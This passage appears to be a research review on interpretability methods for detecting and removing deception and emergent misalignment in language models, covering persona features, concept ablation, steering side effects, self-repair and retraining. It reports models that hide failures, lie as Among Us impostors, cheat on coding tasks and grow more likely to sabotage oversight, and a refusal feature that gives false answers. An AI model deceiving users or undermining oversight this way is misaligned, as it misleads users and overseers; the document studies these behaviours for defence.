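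If this explanation is right, the features should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data. Nadaf tested this by having an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, any difference in the model's activations over the answers had to come from the description of the speaker. Adding directions computed from these differences to the unmodified model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect. However, the model had already been through instruction tuning, so some of what Nadaf found could have come from that stage instead of pretraining.

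Shone and Dunlap looked for the same thing in individual neurons. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the features to particular kinds of text. The four models' pretraining data isn't public, so they ranked a million web pages from an open collection by how strongly the pages activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top pages were often about villains and domination, and many came from fan sites, blogs and opinion columns. Features linked to sarcasm responded to mocking pages on all sorts of subjects.

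They then fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 pages. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't make the models coherently misaligned. Even after GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the pages and put them in a question-and-answer format, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. New questions and answers inspired by random pages produced only 4.0% in the same model.

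The subject matter of the pages matters, and so does something about the format or style of AI-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, in which case a story about a villain would have less effect than an example of an assistant behaving like one. They haven't shown that these pages taught the models the features. Showing this would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

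The original GPT-4o contained the toxic persona latent and behaved well, so the problem is that fine-tuning made the model use the latent too readily. An auditor who wants to restore the original model should therefore return the latent to its earlier level rather than delete it, since deletion would remove something the original model had.

Training doesn't always strengthen a persona. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They suspect that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to teach insecure coding separately from any persona, while LoRA has to rely on a persona that can already do it. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned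 with both methods.

### Editing during training

If fine-tuning works by strengthening an existing feature, a developer could intervene on that feature during training. Two methods do this, but they change the feature in opposite ways.

In 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues computed directions for traits such as evil by comparing average activations. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen's team prevented a model from acquiring a trait by steering it towards that trait during fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the unwanted feature during training. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, describes an early version of this method that ablated chosen SAE latents. In both methods, the developer switches the edit off when training ends.

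To see why ablation changes what a model learns, recall that it passes $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ to the later layers instead of the residual stream $h$, where $d$ is now the unwanted direction. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss. If the gradient with respect to $h'$ is $g'$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $h$:

$$g = g' - (g' \cdot d)\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \cdot d = g' \cdot d - g' \cdot d = 0$$

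Ablating the feature during fine-tuning keeps it from reaching the later layers, so they can't learn to rely on it. The loss also doesn't depend on how much of the feature the earlier layers write, so training doesn't push them to write more. The model has to fit the examples some other way. When the developer removes the ablation, the feature should return at roughly its old strength, although changes made for other reasons could still affect it.

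A simplified example shows how the two methods can both work. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is the sum of a villainous persona, which affects its answers on every subject, and a habit that affects only medical answers. Fine-tuning raises the sum from 0 to 10, and it raises the persona four times as fast as the habit because the persona already exists and only needs strengthening.

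| Edit during training | Gap that training has to close | Persona learned | Medical habit learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ablate the persona | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Add 8 units of persona | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Subtract 8 units of persona | 18 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

The persona column shows how much the model misbehaves on subjects other than medicine after the edit is removed. With the persona ablated, the model can learn only the medical habit. Adding the persona during training already produces most of the behaviour in the examples, so the model has little left to learn, and the added persona is removed afterwards. Subtracting the persona (last row) leaves it stronger, although subtraction seems like the natural way to prevent it. Training compensates by strengthening the persona, and the extra strength remains when the subtraction stops.

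Drake and Eberstadt saw this backfire when they fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the persona direction. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from about 24% to 50% in the smaller one. Steering with random directions didn't raise the rate, and the result held across three training runs at each size. They think the persona is only part of what a model learns from openly harmful advice, so blocking it can be counterproductive.

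Ablation has a better record. Casademunt and colleagues tested the early version on two tasks in which a model could learn either the right lesson or a wrong one from the training data. In one, gender was a misleading clue to the answer, and ablating gender latents stopped the model from using it. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. Ablation worked in 12 of 16 settings. Neither task involves deception, although the researchers were partly motivated by the possibility that a deceptive model could look fine throughout training. Drake and Eberstadt report that the later full version reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

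Nadaf gives the most direct comparison between editing during training and editing afterwards, because both edits used the same persona directions in the same model. Ablating the directions after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment. Ablating them throughout fine-tuning reduced it from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%. Blocking weight updates along the persona directions, without ablating them, left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This last experiment trained fewer of the model's matrices, so it isn't exactly comparable with the ablation experiment, but it suggests that stopping later layers from using the persona directions matters more than stopping weight updates along them.

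However, the model also failed to learn what the examples taught. Its score for giving the narrow kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. In the simplified example, ablation leads the model to learn the medical habit instead, but here no separate habit seems to have formed. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona. Losing the bad advice does no harm, but developers usually fine-tune a model because the data also contains something worth learning, and this experiment doesn't show that ablation can preserve it.

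A developer can also change the training prompts instead of the activations. In inoculation prompting, each training prompt includes wording that makes the bad answer expected, so the answer is weaker evidence about the character giving it. Drake and Eberstadt used this method to reduce misalignment caused by training on insecure code from 4.75% to 0.0%, without having to find a feature first.

### Why unplanted deception is harder

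In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what had caused the misbehaviour, so they could choose test questions that brought it out. Concept ablation also requires the developer to pick the concept before training begins. Without this knowledge, an auditor can fail to remove even a planted fault by steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from general questions, a method Anthropic had used to detect such backdoors, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

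Wang and colleagues also had a clean model for comparison, GPT-4o before the bad fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, which cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. An agent that forges a shipping label may have no honest earlier version. If it learned to cover up failures gradually over months of training, the copy from before that training would differ from it in many other ways.

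Finally, the change was recent and narrow. Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward for this reason. After a short fine-tune on only bad advice, misaligned features should be among the largest changes in the model, and an SAE trained on the original model should still fit the fine-tuned one. The behaviour was also easy for a grading model to spot because the model gave harmful advice openly, such as recommending a bank robbery.

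One of their side experiments is closer to the auditor's problem. They trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although nobody had given it examples of deception. It scored 0% on the questions that had revealed misalignment in the other models, but its toxic persona latent was more active than before, so an auditor could have noticed that something was wrong. This doesn't show whether turning the latent down would have stopped the deception, which matters more for the repair than whether it stops a model from recommending bank robbery.

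## Side effects on other abilities and behaviours

An edit that stops an agent from forging shipping labels is of little use if it also stops the agent from recognising forged ones. Models often need to understand deception or false beliefs for legitimate tasks, such as screening emails for scams, writing crime novels and working out what a confused customer believes. Most suppression experiments so far scored only the unwanted behaviour and perhaps the coherence of the text, so an edited model could pass them and still have lost some of these abilities.

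### What a model needs a concept of deception for

To flag a fake invoice, a model has to represent that somebody wrote it to mislead. If the same feature is active when the model misleads a user, suppressing that feature could make the model accept the invoice as real. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet overlooked a bug when researchers turned down its code-error feature.

The risk depends on which tokens the auditor edits. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it to deflect when the affected user asked. Without steering, the model scored 24 on a 100-point honesty scale. Steering it towards honesty at every token raised the score to 75, while steering only the tokens it generated raised it to 38. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the instruction to deflect before the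 model starts to answer. If so, most of the gain came from changing how the model read its instructions. Editing only the tokens the model generates would therefore leave its reading of scam emails intact, but most of the gain in honesty would be lost.

People ask the model to say false things in fiction, role-play and games. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a Claude Haiku model playing a preschool student. The role made the model more likely to answer "I don't know" to a question it could normally answer. That answer fits the role, though it looks like a lie out of context.

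Herbster and colleagues measured how an edit affects this kind of pretence, although they present the result as a success. In the game *Among Us*, impostors have to lie to the other players to win. Steering the two impostors towards honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 20% with the mirror method, which reflects activations across a threshold, and to 5% with a method that moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target. This is good evidence that steering can suppress lying that nobody told the model to do, but the steering also makes the model a very poor opponent. The drop to 5% probably overstates the effect on lying, because the fixed-target method also considerably reduced the model's general knowledge.

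Removing deception could also weaken a model's ability to predict what others believe, which honesty depends on. Suppose a customer hasn't seen the email that corrected a delivery date. A helpful agent has to represent that the customer believes the old date, and that a vague reply would leave that false belief in place. An agent trying to deceive the customer would need the same prediction. If an edit weakened this ability along with the aim to deceive, the agent might mislead customers more often by accident. This is an inference from what deception requires, not a measured effect.

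The edit by Lim and colleagues made the model reveal the secret key on every prompt where it had been hiding it. This looked more like a complete removal of deception than any other experiment's result, but it is also the clearest evidence of a side effect, because a model can keep a secret without lying, for example by declining to share a user's password.

### A safeguard that looked like lying

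An auditor could also find a real cause, edit it precisely, and still regret the edit. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could easily have ended that way. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, but the numbers are striking.

Researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, and it chose the false answer to the rest.

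An internal feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. This makes the model's wrong answers look even more like deception, because it seemed to represent the truth while stating something else, which is roughly how researchers define a lie.

But Goel and colleagues traced the errors to a refusal feature. They call it "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. Some attention heads normally pick out the correct option and carry it to the answer. When the harmful statement was present, the refusal feature combined with features that detect harm to reduce these heads' attention to the correct option. Both options then got similar attention, and the wrong one was often slightly ahead.

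The score of 48.1% fits this explanation, since it is about what tossing a coin would give. A model that deliberately misled the user on every question would have scored close to zero. But a model that misled the user on half the questions and answered the rest correctly would also score about 50%, so the score alone can't rule out deliberate deception, and the tracing is better evidence.

Suppressing the single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, so that one feature accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. The edit was excellent by the standards of the experiments in the previous sections, but deploying it would have been a mistake because the feature is part of the model's defences against misuse. With the feature suppressed, the model gives correct answers to people who have just stated a harmful purpose.

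The damage might extend well beyond multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism when a user lists medical symptoms and the model recommends a doctor, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a legitimate one. The evidence in these cases is how the features interact, while the 93% comes only from the multiple-choice questions. Still, an auditor who suppressed this feature to make the model more honest could also make it more willing to forge invoices.

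Giving false answers is not a very good safeguard. A user who has an innocent purpose but phrases a question clumsily gets a false answer without warning, and an open refusal would protect everyone just as well. The sensible fix would keep the detection of harm and change the response, which deletion can't do. Retraining might, since the base model (the version before training as an assistant) answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statement. The later training therefore either created the behaviour or extended it to multiple-choice questions.

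### What steering costs in fluency and knowledge

Even an edit with the right target can make a model worse at other tasks. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scores steered answers for fluency as well as control. According to Herbster and colleagues, it found that simple prompting outperforms steering. This matters less for removing deception than for changing a model's style, because a deceptive model may have reasons to ignore a request to be honest. Glover's models mostly ignored such requests when they had orders to hide a problem.

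Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor reputation to badly chosen examples and layers. In April 2026, they published their own threshold methods, designed to limit the damage, and compared them with steering every token uniformly. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Steering of Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty when told to deflect (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | MMLU accuracy |
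|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | About 69% |
| Fixed target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

When prompted to be honest and not steered, the model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence. No method fully restored the honesty score to 93, and the methods that came closest reduced the model's knowledge the most. The mirror method lowered the model's MMLU score by only about three points but recovered little more than half of the missing honesty.

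The coherence figures are high partly because Herbster and colleagues kept only combinations of layer and strength whose coherence was at least 90% of the unsteered, honest model's. The figures therefore show that such settings exist, but an auditor who picked a layer and strength without a search could do much worse. In a similar experiment on compassion, uniform steering at higher strengths pushed MMLU accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

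The fixed-target method leaves honest text alone, but it did badly on MMLU because exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, and in Llama their tokens fell around or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, the target is 12, and a neutral token sits at 3.9. The mirror method moves a token by a multiple of its distance from the threshold. At the strength in the table, the multiple is 8, so the token moves by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, to 4.7. The fixed-target method moves the same token to 12, just as it would a strongly dishonest one.

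This problem did not occur in Qwen3.6-27B, where the fixed-target method preserved the model's abilities. But auditors can't know in advance where a new model's neutral text will fall, so they need to test the edit on ordinary tasks as well as on lies.

Short tests can also miss damage that builds up over time. In ten-turn conversations with uniform steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18%, while it stayed stable with the mirror method. An agent that works on a task for hours would have far more opportunity to start repeating itself than a chatbot answering one question.

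### Spillover between behaviours

A model can stay fluent and knowledgeable while its behaviour changes in unintended ways. Siu and colleagues built *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of 17 safety datasets, to look for such changes. According to Herbster and colleagues, its results showed substantial entanglement, meaning that changes in the targeted behaviour often came with changes in others. They also point out that the benchmark doesn't check whether the steered text is coherent. An auditor would need to test for both unintended changes and incoherence, because a model that produces nonsense can score as harmless.

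In work by Xiong and colleagues, cited by Herbster and colleagues, steering models for harmless purposes made it easier for users to jailbreak them, or get round their safety training. Anyone certifying an edit meant to remove deception should therefore retest how the model handles dangerous requests, even though the edit doesn't target that behaviour.

*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with features for the "Dark Triad", psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissism and the rate of harmful choices both rose when these features were turned down, the opposite of the expected effect. There were only five samples per condition, so this is no more than a hint. But Lim and colleagues similarly found that turning concealment features up made the model reveal more, so the direction of an edit doesn't reliably predict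 the direction of its effect.

In the same experiment, steering changed the model's exploitative behaviour without changing how much it deceived. This suggests that different kinds of bad conduct depend on different parts of the model, so an auditor might be able to edit one without disturbing the others. But a model edited to stop lying could still exploit people openly.

### What a model says about its own experience

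Editing deception features can also change what a model says about its own consciousness, which an auditor might not think to test. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was conscious while steering features for deception and role-play. With two to four of these features turned down, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials, with answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With them turned up, it did so in 16% and otherwise tended to call itself a program or a machine.

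Whatever the explanation, a developer would want to know about this effect before releasing the edited model. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for instance, its models should not confidently claim that they are or aren't conscious. But the effect seems limited to unusual conversations. The model made no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or consciousness as a topic, or with no preparatory prompt, however the latents were set.

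Berg and colleagues argue that the result counts against dismissing such claims as role-play. If the model were playing a conscious character, turning role-play latents up should produce more claims, but it produced fewer. They write that, taken at face value, this implies the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They add that the same latents affect honesty in general. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and the gap appeared in 28 of 29 categories. But both scores come from edited models, so the gap could arise because turning the latents up damages accuracy, even if turning them down doesn't make the model more truthful than it was before editing.

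A more mundane explanation is that developers train models to deny being conscious, and the edit weakens that training. Berg and colleagues made the same edits while the model answered violent, sexual and political requests, which developers also train models to avoid, and found little change. The edits therefore probably don't weaken safety training in general, but a model could have learned to deny consciousness separately, so they could still weaken that training alone.

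*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favours a possibility that Berg and colleagues list among their own limitations. People often write about their inner lives, and a model trained on that writing may produce similar descriptions without representing this as an act. The deception latents would then have nothing to respond to, which explains how the model's claims about its inner life can survive when those latents are turned down. It is less clear why turning them up would nearly eliminate the claims.

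Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read from a model's activations whether it treats yes or no as the true answer to a question, regardless of the answer it gives. The training data included cases where the two differ, such as when a prompt orders the model to answer "Yes" to everything. Their most reliable probe detected apparent lies when models denied knowing about things like fraud and hacking, but it detected no such mismatch when models denied being sentient.

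A self-focusing prompt like the one in the steering experiment raised Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of claiming sentience from 0.22 to 0.45, but the probe's reading barely moved, from 0.20 to 0.22. So if either the old denials or the new claims were insincere, it was the new claims. The prompt may also just have confused the model, as its probability of saying that humans are sentient fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

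To reconcile the two results, Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering changes what the model believes. Turning down deception latents would then make the model represent itself as having experience, rather than stop it from lying about its experience. The obvious test is to run the probes during steering, which nobody has done yet, and the two teams also used different versions of Llama. I would also be cautious about the latents' labels, because one is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", yet turning it up made the model say that it was artificial.

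If steering can change what a model represents as true, an agent that admits a failure it hid before the auditor's repair may have become honest, or it may have become too ready to believe that it failed. Glover's steered sales assistant, which exaggerated the battery's defect, could be an example of either.

### Whether a model's parts have one job each

An edit's side effects depend partly on whether the edited part does anything else. For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which is why they built SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained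 unexplained.

If these figures hold for the neurons behind deception, an edit to 500 poles would touch about 50 that have two jobs or no known one. But Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single thing, and "one main job" often includes small related offshoots. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. By the same standard, a neuron that responded to lies, scams, bluffs and fictional villains could count as having one job. It would be easy to understand, but deleting it would also badly damage the model's handling of scams, bluffs and fiction.

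The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some mixed unrelated functions. For an auditor, this suggests editing a neuron only where it fires strongly, because its effects are largest and its description is most accurate there.

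A judging model could use the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the test compared passages that strongly activate the neuron with random text. For a deception neuron, that is much easier than telling a fabricated report from an honest one about the same failed task.

Shone and Dunlap's estimate of about 1% counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output suggests a single function, but deleting it could damage the model's answers about both hacking and the Bible. A low rate of simultaneous mixing therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will affect only its target.

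In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied by repeating the sparsity test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design.

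This suggests that checking an edit gets harder as models grow, because more neurons contribute to each token and any of them might depend on the one the auditor removed. It doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has one function, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and use each for one thing.

The choice of test passages also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual prompts. This question is relevant to deception because a neuron could behave one way on ordinary web pages and another way when an agent has a failure to hide. A survey of ordinary text would probably record only the first behaviour.

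Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to represent overlapping concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Even if neurons are free of overlap, most of the edits in the earlier experiments act on the residual stream, where removing one direction also shifts any concept that overlaps with it. Switching off a neuron is more selective because it removes only what that neuron writes to the residual stream, not similar contributions from elsewhere.

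Shone and Dunlap found that well-chosen neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, so an auditor could reasonably start by editing such neurons. But they also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a lie is at least as complicated as a fact, the auditor would also have to edit many neurons and check what else each one does.

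## Why the behaviour can survive or return

If an edited agent still forges labels, the auditor may have deleted the wrong feature. The forging can also continue after the auditor deletes a feature that helped cause it. Another feature may be enough to produce the forging, later layers may compensate for the deletion, or the dictionary may have captured only part of the concept. Even if the forging stops, further training can bring it back.

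### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose an agent lies whenever the activations of two features add up to more than 2, and each activation is 3 when the agent finds the unreadable attachment. One feature might track pleasing the user and the other avoiding blame. Ablating either one leaves a total of 3, so the agent still lies. It stops only when both are ablated. An auditor who tests one feature at a time will therefore wrongly rule out both. Testing pairs would catch them, but 100 candidate features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the auditor doesn't know how many features jointly cause the lying.

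Much work on steering assumes that a single direction controls a behaviour. As *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains, adding that direction should then produce the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress it. In the example, each feature passes only the first test. If both features start at 0, adding 3 to either one makes the agent lie, but ablating either one from the original state changes nothing. Redundancy could therefore explain why Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment were often poor at removing it.

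Steering can hide the problem. If the auditor subtracts 5 from one feature, that feature falls from 3 to −2, the total falls to 1, and the agent stops lying. But the other feature is still at 3. On an errand where that second feature rises to 5, the total is 3 and the agent lies again.

Something similar may have happened in a 2024 study in which Farrell and colleagues used SAE features to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so they had to make them negative. Making a single feature negative could remove the knowledge behind some questions with little effect outside biology. Editing several features at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method. An auditor who edits every redundant cause of a lie might cause similar side effects.

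Ablating a direction computed from averages can remove several causes of lying at once, but it can fail when only one of them is active. Suppose two features each average 3 in lies and 0 in honest answers. The difference is (3, 3), and ablating that direction reduces both features to 0 in the average lie. When only one feature is active, ablation turns (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5). This prevents the lie if lying depends on the features' sum, which is now 0. If the model lies whenever either feature exceeds 2, it will still lie, because the first feature remains at 2.5. The average didn't represent this case.

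Real models distribute computation in this way. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for the neurons that determine whether four open models label a statement true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin by which it favoured the right answer. The researchers then set those neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite statement, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. The margin fell by 53% to 57%, but on average the models still favoured the right answer.

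A fact can depend on many neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on research by Shone and Dunlap, removing a fact took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When they intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. An edit to a lying agent might likewise replace one false report with another.

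### Compensation by later layers

In the example, ablating one feature leaves the other where it was. In a real model, later layers may also change their contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the original answer, and late MLP layers that had been suppressing that answer suppressed it less. This compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, was only partial.

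Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They measured it with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount it adds to the correct token's logit by itself. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit after ablation and the change in the head's direct effect:

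$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the rescaling step before the output. Ablation shortens the residual stream vector, and rescaling then enlarges what remains, as in the earlier three-number example.

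They doubted that self-repair had one clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it does, at least on their true-or-false task. They varied the signal in the one or two core neurons using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer was close to a straight line:

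$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The component normally contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts against the right answer. Without the core signal, it contributes +1. If the core neurons were adding 5 on their own, removing their signal lowers the total by only 3, because this component's contribution rises by 2. The component follows the same rule before and after the edit, even though the model appears to have repaired itself.

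Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The other 16 weakened along with the core signal. That ratio may not hold for the rest of the model, because they tested only components whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth. Where they checked for rescaling, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation.

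If compensation comes from fixed connections, an auditor can look for the components that will compensate before making the edit. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict a component's slope from the weights alone, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Compensation can also make a feature look less important than it is when it is ablated, so a search based on ablation could discard a real cause of the lie.

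Adding up the effects of single edits can also underestimate their combined effect. In models with two core neurons, weakening both slightly changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron is weakened, the other carries part of the signal. These results all come from one task with a one-word answer. An agent that forges a label produces hundreds of tokens, and compensation could be weaker or stronger in that setting.

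### Models that recover mid-answer

A steered model can also recover while it writes, by reacting to the text it has already produced. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while turning up a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering was on the whole time, and the corrected answer still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

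Llama 3.3 70B recovered like this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers.

The model may not need to detect the steering to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy, which restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3%. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

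The model's behaviour after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave it an on-topic opening of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 latents associated with self-correction cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random latents did not reduce it.

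This could interfere with a repair that steers an agent towards honesty. The agent might start to admit that the attachment was unreadable, then "correct" itself and report success. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and developers often tell agents to stay on task. But McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant topics, and they list honesty as an open question. Resistance to honesty steering may be rarer, because an honest admission of failure fits the conversation, while a paragraph about body positions is obviously a mistake in an answer about probability. It could also be harder to detect, since their count includes only recoveries that the model announced.

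### What the dictionary leaves out

An auditor who edits SAE latents can remove only what the dictionary contains. In the earlier two-number model, secrecy had the direction (0.6, 0.8), apology (1, 0) and invoices (0, 1). Suppose the SAE never learned the secrecy latent. Activations of (3, 4), which carry secrecy at strength 5, would then appear as apology at 3 and invoices at 4, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect secrecy. Deleting apology would leave (0, 4), which still carries secrecy at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Deleting both would remove the secrecy, but also the agent's ability to apologise or handle invoices.

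A dictionary can also contain the concept but split it over many latents. It might have one latent for hiding that a file is missing and another for hiding that a payment failed. If all the auditor's transcripts involve missing files, the search will find only the first latent. The edited agent would then pass every test involving missing files and still lie about payments.

Some of the concept may also be in the reconstruction error, which clamping a latent doesn't change. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of attempts to remove sensitive knowledge by editing SAE features. Such methods assume that the information is stored in a few identifiable places, and a change in the model's answers doesn't guarantee that it is gone.

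Cammarata would avoid reconstruction error by studying the network's own neurons instead of a second network's approximation of them. Redundancy would still be a problem, because the auditor may have to find a hundred neurons that share one function.

### Return after further training

Developers often go on training a model after an audit. Suppose the auditor has projected the secrecy direction $d$ out of a matrix of weights, so that $d^\top W' = 0$ and the component can no longer write secrecy to the residual stream. A simple training step then changes the matrix to

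$$W'' = W' - \eta\, g z^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^\top W'' = -\eta\,(d \cdot g)\, z^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $z$ holds the component's internal activations, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's output. Unless $d \cdot g$ is zero, the component can write along $d$ again after a single training step. If the training rewards lies that depend on secrecy, each step will tend to strengthen the secrecy feature. Later layers can still read this feature after the edit, so the model only has to relearn how to write it.

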